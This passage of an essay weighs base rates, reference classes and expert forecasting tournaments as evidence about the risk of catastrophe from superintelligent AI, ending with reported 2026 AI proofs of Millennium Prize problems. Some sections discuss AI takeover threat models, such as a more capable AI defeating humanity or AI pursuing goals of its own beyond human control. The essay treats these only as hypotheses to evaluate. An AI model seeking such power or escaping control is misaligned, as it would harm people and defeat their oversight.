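Ehrlich's famine forecast was mistaken. In other cases, people heard the warning and prevented the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe seasonal thinning over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues later simulated a world that had kept producing more CFCs every year,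 and it lost about two-thirds of its ozone layer by 2065.

Landau-Taylor lists the replacement of CFCs among the problems that industry solved in its normal operation. But he also says that most wealthy countries passed laws requiring companies to clean up their pollution. Governments passed such laws partly because scientists had warned them, so a record of failed prophecies should leave those warnings out.

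The Y2K bug is a disputed example. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would confuse 2000 with 1900. In September 1999 a US Senate committee worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, and a mild economic downturn at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Very little happened. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending on preparation, and people who led the repairs said they had averted a crisis.

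Countries that seemed badly prepared also came through well, which counts against this explanation. *Y2K Aftermath*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called this "somewhat surprising" and suggested that forecasters had lacked good information about how much other countries depended on computers and how ready they were. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, thought there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because embarrassed organizations kept quiet, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The bug was real and some of the repairs were surely necessary, but it is unknown how much of the money was well spent. Slate found that no government, private or academic body had gone back to check.

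People sometimes ignore correct warnings. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded gasoline would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the government noticed. The United States did not ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Lists of failed prophecies omit warnings like Henderson's because they came true, although he was predicting slow poisoning rather than the end of the world.

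A warning can also give a probability of disaster, which may be accurate even if the disaster doesn't happen. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. The absence of war does not show that his estimate was wrong, and it is even weaker evidence about what a nuclear war would have done. Landau-Taylor gives separate evidence against some of the feared effects, such as the smoke from burning oil wells in 1991, which did not rise as high as predicted. But nobody has fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so forecasts of its effects have never been fully tested.

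The fears of the 1930s were partly right. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that air power would be the main cause when "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War, but civilization survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

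### Ten warnings that all pass

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, that counts more against a confident warning than a tentative one. Suppose ten people each warn of a different catastrophe, the risks are independent, and none of the catastrophes happens by its deadline. The table gives the probability of that outcome if all ten people had the odds right.

| Chance each person gave | Probability that all ten catastrophes fail to happen |
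|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99¹⁰, about 90% |
| 10% | 0.9¹⁰, about 35% |
| 50% | 0.5¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.1¹⁰, 1 in 10 billion |

If ten predicted catastrophes all fail to happen, that is strong evidence against forecasters who were 90 percent sure of each one, but it is unremarkable if they gave each a 10 percent chance. A skeptic who saw no danger gave this outcome a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio against the 10 percent forecasters is about 2.9 in the skeptic's favor. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely would now give the 10 percent estimate about a 26 percent chance of being right. A longer record would be stronger evidence, since with 29 such warnings the probability that every catastrophe fails to happen drops below 5 percent.

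Real records are less informative than this calculation suggests, because it includes only warnings whose time periods have ended. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century gives only about a 2.6 percent chance of disaster in the first twenty-five years. The calculation must also exclude warnings that people acted on. And if several of the ten people were warning of the same nuclear war, its absence counts as only one outcome.

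The best-known prophets, such as Baldwin and Ehrlich, spoke as if disaster were certain, and their record is a good reason to distrust anyone who sounds equally sure. MIRI's estimate of above 90 percent without government intervention is similarly confident, although it is conditional and has no deadline that has passed. The record is much weaker evidence against someone who gives AI doom a 10 percent chance. Landau-Taylor complains that cautious wording keeps its users from ever being publicly proven wrong, and a single 10 percent forecast is indeed nearly impossible to refute, whether it came from careful analysis or a vague feeling.

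### Nobody is left to record an extinction

Every past warning of human extinction has been wrong, but nobody would be here to count a correct one. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that nobody can tell whether doomsday preachers are good at predicting extinction. The post relies on an argument that *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) made mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

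Suppose that 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and that people survive an eruption only 10 percent of the time. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from this frequency would put it at about 9 percent instead of 50 percent. In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a disaster in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). As *Q* approaches zero, so does this share, for any *P* below 1. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot reliably estimate from history the frequency of events that would certainly kill everyone.

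If so, the ten-warnings calculation would not work for extinction. Survivors would find ten quiet outcomes whatever the true odds had been, so those outcomes would not be evidence even against the prophets who were 90 percent sure. But this does not excuse most of the famous failures, because Ehrlich's famines, the collapse in World3 and Baldwin's ruined Europe would all have left many people alive to record them.

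The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the excuse fails for extinction as well. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he agrees that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true risk would suggest, but argues that having survived for a long time is itself evidence that the risk is low. With the numbers above, 55 percent of the planets would still have people after one period, but only about 0.25 percent after ten. If the chance of an eruption were 1 percent per period, about 91 percent would still have people after ten. People alive after ten periods therefore have strong evidence for the lower risk.

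Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. Suppose that there have been *k* eruptions in *n* periods and that people survived them all. If *p* is the chance of an eruption and *q* the chance of surviving one, the probability of this history is

(number of ways to place *k* eruptions in *n* periods) × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *q*ᵏ

The last factor, *q*ᵏ, is the same for every value of *p*, so it does not affect which value best fits the history. The remaining factors are the formula for the probability that a coin lands heads *k* times in *n* flips, so the best-fitting value of *p* is *k*/*n*.

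Thomas argues that people can learn from their survival even though they could not have observed their own extinction. He compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives safely on Mars and would have been there to see it if everyone on Earth had died. When Jill learns that people on Earth have lasted a long time with few eruptions, she can reasonably conclude that eruptions there are rare. Jack knows the same history. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack, and it's hard to see how that could tell him anything about volcanoes. Thomas acknowledges that his full argument depends on the disputed question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Still, his reply seems stronger than the original argument, which explains why survivors see few disasters but leaves out what they can learn from surviving.

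If Thomas is right, past survival is evidence about the risk of extinction, and its strength depends on how long the danger has existed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used the history of *Homo sapiens* to set an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. By Thomas's account, 200,000 years of survival favor an annual risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. The record for technology is far shorter. If human inventions had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had about a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026. The record includes no trials of superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet.

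## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Taking an outside view of superintelligence means comparing it with other cases, and the result depends heavily on which cases you choose. Philosophers and forecasters call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different base rates. An insurer could calculate different accident rates for 30-year-old drivers, Chicago drivers and sports-car drivers, and a 30-year-old who drives a sports car in Chicago belongs to all three groups.

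Choosing which past cases to use is a small problem in car insurance. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the choice might change an insurer's estimate by about 20 percent. The choice is harder in politics, and they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons as different as religious prophecies, electricity, the invention of farming and the arrival of human beings.

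### Doomsday beliefs and ordinary technologies

The least favorable reference class for the doom argument is "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". A LessWrong user called taw argued that such beliefs have never come true, and that people should therefore dismiss the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself. Yudkowsky describes the argument in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). This class groups people by what they believed and contains no information about machines. A success rate of zero is also less decisive than it looks, because every invention had one until it first worked.

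Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with general-purpose technologies, meaning inventions that change most of the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, but they reject treating it as something like a separate species. They divide the process into four stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, early adoption of those products, and the slower adaptation of organizations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large effects to take decades. Narayanan gives the example of factory owners, who had to rearrange whole buildings before they benefited from electric motors.

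This forecast does not require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, which gives people many chances to intervene after developers have built it. The speed at which AI changes workplaces and institutions could count against their view, but they say a new breakthrough in AI's abilities should not.

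The case for safety in "AI as Normal Technology" needs more than a comparison with electricity. The paper argues that people can control AI without aligning its goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The history of electricity can't support that claim, because electricity has no goals. The paper also offers "normal technology" partly as a prescription for how people should treat AI, and a base rate can't show that people will follow it.

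Critics dispute both the comparison and the forecast. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment will be enough. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor see little room for compromise between the two views, and expect that if their own is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong.

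### Jumps in the growth rate

The economist Robin Hanson looks at a much longer history. Hanson (1998), *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, found that a few eras of steady exponential growth fit estimates of world output over two million years well. The main eras were hunting, farming and industry, and output grew about a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. He took this as weak evidence that another era might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. He later added the growth of animal brains as an earlier era. Yudkowsky lists Hanson's figures as follows.

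| Era | Began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Hanson extrapolated from these a doubling time of one to two weeks for the next era. With only three jumps to learn from, the data allow a wide range of other answers. For example, a hundredfold speed-up from a doubling time of 15 years would give about eight weeks. The quantity that doubles also changes between eras, from brain size to population to the economy.

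History may not divide into separate eras. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution than ever before, but that a continuous acceleration could also explain this. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI arrival dates was mentioned in the first section, is more cautious in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report for Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He concludes that because growth has sped up greatly over history, people who don't trust any detailed explanation of why should give some probability to its happening again.

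This class makes sudden, radical change look much more plausible than the record of ordinary technologies does, but it doesn't make extinction look likely. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world, but this took thousands of years, and industry eventually made most people richer. Hanson himself thinks AI doom is unlikely, partly because in the earlier transitions large parts of the world sped up together, and no small part suddenly wiped out the rest.

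### A more capable newcomer

People who expect doom often compare the arrival of superintelligence to a weaker species or society meeting a more capable one. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, and the Americas lost most of their native population in the centuries after 1492. These cases suggest a high risk to the weaker side, but others don't. Rats, dogs and crows live successfully among humans, and Japan kept its independence after much stronger powers forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. The base rate depends on which encounters someone counts and how much weight they give to deaths from disease. Disease killed a large share of Native Americans and has no obvious equivalent in an encounter with AI.

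Narayanan and Kapoor object that animal extinctions are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are right, but those are earlier steps in the doom argument, and the species comparison is relevant to its last premise, that humanity would lose a conflict with a more capable opponent. The history of technology is more relevant to how quickly people will build and adopt AI. People who choose different reference classes disagree partly because each uses one class to answer every part of the question.

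### Counting seventy years of failure

The arrival of human-level AI is the part of the question that suits a formula best. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

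(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A long run of failures therefore lowers the estimate but never to zero.

If the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 count as 70 failures to build human-level AI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. The chance of another failure is 71/72. If that failure happens, the chance of failing again the year after is 72/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

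71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12 percent.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows that this calculation starts with far too high a chance of success. Someone using the same rule in 1956 would have given AI researchers a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would be 99 percent. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. This initial error keeps the rule's estimates too high even after decades of failure.

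Davidson fixes this by starting with a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N* and he otherwise follows Laplace, then after *n* failures the chance in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's *N* is 2. Here are the results after 70 failures.

| Assumed chance in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
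| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

In the last row, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,070. Davidson points out that people who give a very low probability on these grounds are mainly assuming that human-level AI would take hundreds or thousands of years, and are relying only slightly on the fact that nobody has built it yet.

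He had to go back to reference classes to choose a starting chance, and he considers all his arguments from them fairly weak. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for the list containing only successes, he got a cautious estimate of 1/300. Transformations of work and society on the scale of AI are so rare that he put the chance below 1/130. When only people were working on notable mathematical conjectures, they solved them at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He also reasoned that scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that a chance much above 1/100 for each would imply more successes than anyone should expect. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

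### What counts as a trial?

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because a year of AI research in 1956 involved a handful of people and very weak computers. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One counts each 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and the other counts each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Under both definitions, a year of rapid growth contains more trials than a slow one. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, while the number of researchers in the United States had historically grown by about 4 percent. Computing power had grown much faster, as prices fell and companies spent more.

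Davidson's table gives the probability, as of the start of 2021, that somebody will build AI by the end of 2036 that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a human.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

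His overall estimate was 8 percent, assuming a 10 percent initial chance that such AI is impossible. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent, so the same method applied to the same history of failure can support answers that differ by more than a factor of ten.

A LessWrong reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues in defense that the trials are a convenient fiction and that the results depend mainly on the chosen inputs. When he modeled AI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the yearly chances were much lower at first, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model.

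A more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out how close today's systems are to the goal. He wanted a starting point that could be adjusted using other evidence, and he acknowledges that some people consider the omitted evidence the most important. Anyone who uses his 2021 figures unchanged is also ignoring the abilities AI systems have gained since.

### Reference class tennis

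Yudkowsky calls trading rival comparisons "reference class tennis". To show that he can do it too, he puts self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the moment when human design began to replace evolution. Anyone who expected things to continue roughly as before would have been badly wrong both times. He says that whatever happens with AI, somebody will be able to claim afterward that it obviously belonged in their class and not the others.

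He mainly objects to people using the phrase "outside view" to end an argument. The experiments that support the outside view involved tasks such as homework, where the new case was as similar to the many past cases as they were to one another. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. A forecaster with past cases like these can reasonably rely on them alone, but he thinks nobody has such cases for self-improving AI. He would rather reason about causes and accept that his predictions will be weak and vague.

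A practical test, based on the barrel example, is that the new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. Kahneman's textbook team passed easily because it was another curriculum team. Superintelligence fails for every class proposed here, although Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that AI differs from electricity in the ways that matter.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had discussed the details of AI with Yudkowsky for years and had never tried to halt the conversation. He thought the two kinds of reasoning lie on a continuum, and that the important question is how well grounded the concepts are. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how well earlier thinkers had done with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair request, because vague causal predictions are hard to score and the people who made them can easily remember them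 as successes.

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants people to stop using the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he lists things he had heard people call the outside view, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts, distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction, and plain intuition about what is likely. He had also heard people call the same model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. The other methods may be good, but the experiments on reference classes are not evidence for them, and he thinks the shared name gives them undeserved credibility.

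A critical review on LessWrong defended the term "outside view" as useful and argued that people should ask each other what they mean by it. Asking seems sufficient. Someone who says that doom is unlikely "on the outside view" should be able to name the reference class, say how many cases it contains and explain why AI belongs in it. If they can't, they are probably expressing an intuition.

### When "AI is different" becomes an excuse

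Believers in AI doom can also misuse the reference class problem. In a 2008 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next great change as an exception, as investors did when they said the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. For instance, if someone pointed out that new technologies usually meet bottlenecks, a believer could reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around them. The same reply can be used against any precedent, and nobody can check it because superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

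Claims that AI differs from past cases are more useful when they specify a property and its consequences. For example, developers can copy a trained AI system onto thousands of computers, whereas a skilled worker takes decades to raise and train. This distinguishes AI from most earlier technologies, and people can observe how it affects the speed at which AI spreads. The claim that AI "will be smarter than us" is much harder to check because it doesn't specify what the extra intelligence could achieve or how quickly.

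In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 exchange on a futurist mailing list, one participant proposed treating claims of uniqueness as a reference class. Researchers could collect predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before, then count how many came true and how long they took. Another participant answered that if a class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view. The count would still be a useful check on both sides, because it would include the atomic bomb as well as the failed apocalypses.

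Averaging over several classes still requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record of technologies implies a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and the record of more capable species implies 30 percent. With 90 percent of the weight on technologies and 10 percent on species, the average is about 3.1 percent. With weights of 70 and 30 percent, it is about 9.1 percent. In both cases, nearly all of the estimate comes from the species comparison. Past cases can't determine how much weight that comparison should get, because that depends on whether future AI will pursue goals of its own, as a species does, or remain a tool. The outside view alone therefore can't establish whether P(doom) is low or high.

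### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay concludes that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgment. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor see no suitable reference class and no theory that could take its place.

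That leaves judgment, and they doubt that anyone can measure a forecaster's skill at estimating such risks. Someone who predicts elections well may have no special insight into AI. Skill is also hard to measure when events are rare, which they illustrate with two imaginary forecasters. One gives the true probability of every event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. With a standard scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better. With another common method, it would take about a trillion.

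They object to restricting people's freedom based on a risk estimate that nobody can justify, and they want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they think forecasts of nearer milestones in AI can be useful.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events can help policymakers. A summary of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately and complement tools such as scenario planning. The argument is persuasive for milestones that will or won't be reached within a few years, as Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. It is less persuasive for extinction, because nobody could check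 the forecast afterward.

Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether a government can justify acting on probabilities of AI doom to citizens who disagree with them. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something and so doesn't require a reference class. This objection shows only that people can have such probabilities without a reference class, not that a government can justify acting on them.

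A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found a more damaging problem. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They answer part of this objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a principle about how governments should act under uncertainty, and people can accept it without believing that the risk is small.

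The lack of past AI disasters doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far. This would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to existing AI, and the worry is about systems that nobody has built.

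## How have forecasters and experts done on AI so far?

Simon, Minsky and the other pioneers chose what to predict and how to phrase it. Since 2022, researchers have put the same precisely worded questions about AI to hundreds of people. They can now score some of the answers, though hardly any of the scored questions concern catastrophe. Most groups, including people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The people who expected the fastest progress have also made some wrong predictions.

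### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had made very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and similar threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

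The institute released the results in July 2023 with *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. After months of discussion, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3 percent, about eight times as high.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

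| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

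Both groups were surprised, and the superforecasters were more surprised. The four results are not independent, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models explains all of them. A fairer likelihood ratio in favor of the experts is therefore nearer to that of a single question, which is between 2 and 4. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give about 65.

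The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on all of these AI and climate questions, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

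Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. This seems to favor the outside view, in the loose sense that includes extending trends, but many of the questions suited such rules because they were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The institute reports the result for all the questions together, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the jump in AI's abilities.

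Forecasters and experts may have erred on AI partly because they underestimated how much companies would spend. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar compared the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated annual spending growth at 34 to 91 percent, compared with 6 to 11 percent for the superforecasters and 6 to 20 percent for the experts.

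### A panel of experts and seven famous problems

The institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. They include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Narayanan, who thinks extinction estimates are too unreliable for policy, co-wrote the paper.

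The panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Asked which of three scenarios the average panelist would say the world was in by 2030, the experts gave 23 percent to "rapid" progress and 28 percent to "slow". They were therefore forecasting other people's opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after readers found an error in how it had framed such a question.

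One question from the panel's second survey has since become a test of its forecasts. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven hard math problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The survey asked how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially assist in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, collected between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median expert gave 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

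Many of those who gave low probabilities cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what that rate alone would give. If solutions arrived at random, on average once every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years would be 1 − e^(−*t*/25). Counting from the end of the survey, *t* is about 2.3 years for the end of 2027, 5.3 for 2030 and 15.3 for 2040.

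| By the end of | Base rate alone, any solver | Median expert, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

For the first five years, the median expert gave AI about the same chance that an outsider would have given human mathematicians based only on their record. This may be a coincidence, since panelists gave many other reasons for their forecasts.

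On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute expertise on the subject.

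In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an advance whose timing nobody could predict. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

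### Was the panel wrong?

The panel's question has not resolved, and its 2027 part will almost certainly resolve "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the project, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is. Its prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

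The two-year wait runs from September 2026 to September 2028, so neither proof can count by the end of 2027. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. But it defended its "unhurried" evaluation and said mathematicians still had to reach a rigorous human understanding of the proof. Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave a probability of 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

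Experts who gave 10 percent for 2027 will therefore score well, but for reasons unrelated to what AI could do. The 2030 forecast is more informative because, under the two-year rule, it covers solutions published by the end of 2028. The median expert thought AI was unlikely to produce a solution by then that the institute would accept, but AI solved two of the problems within about 14 months of the survey. Some of the low estimates may still have reflected an expectation that mathematicians would be slow to accept a solution, since the Poincaré prize was awarded more than seven years after the proof was published.

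A later forecast is harder to excuse this way. Williams reports that in a 2026 survey by the same panel, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The question would have been pointless if a solution counted only after a two-year wait, so they were presumably forecasting a proof rather than a prize. The Riemann hypothesis was then proved more than a month before the year ended. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

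These are only a few questions about one subject, and an event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Low forecasts were also sometimes right. In the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), the crowd gave a 0.1 percent chance that this would happen before July 2025, and it did not. Another Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, has a crowd forecast of 58 percent, but it counts solutions by anyone, human or AI.

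Inside-view arguments misled some panelists in the same direction as the base rate. Some argued from how AI works that language models match patterns and could not produce the deep new ideas these problems need. Others said that winning at the olympiad, where the techniques are known, showed little about problems that can take a whole career. Panelists who gave high probabilities often relied on a single statement from January 2025, when the head of Google DeepMind said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland asked himself whether the man was serious or exaggerating, then gave the statement more weight than anything else.

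The base rate described how often human mathematicians had succeeded, but by 2026 thousands of AI agents were working on the problems too. A forecaster in 2025 could have started from that rate and asked how much the number and ability of solvers was about to change, but would have had to guess the answer. The top quarter of experts gave a probability of at least 50 percent for 2030, and the bottom quarter gave 10 percent or less. If the Clay Institute accepts either proof in time, the top quarter will have given the outcome at least five times the probability that the bottom quarter did. That would be a good but not decisive reason to trust the top quarter more about AI and mathematics.

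### Later revisions

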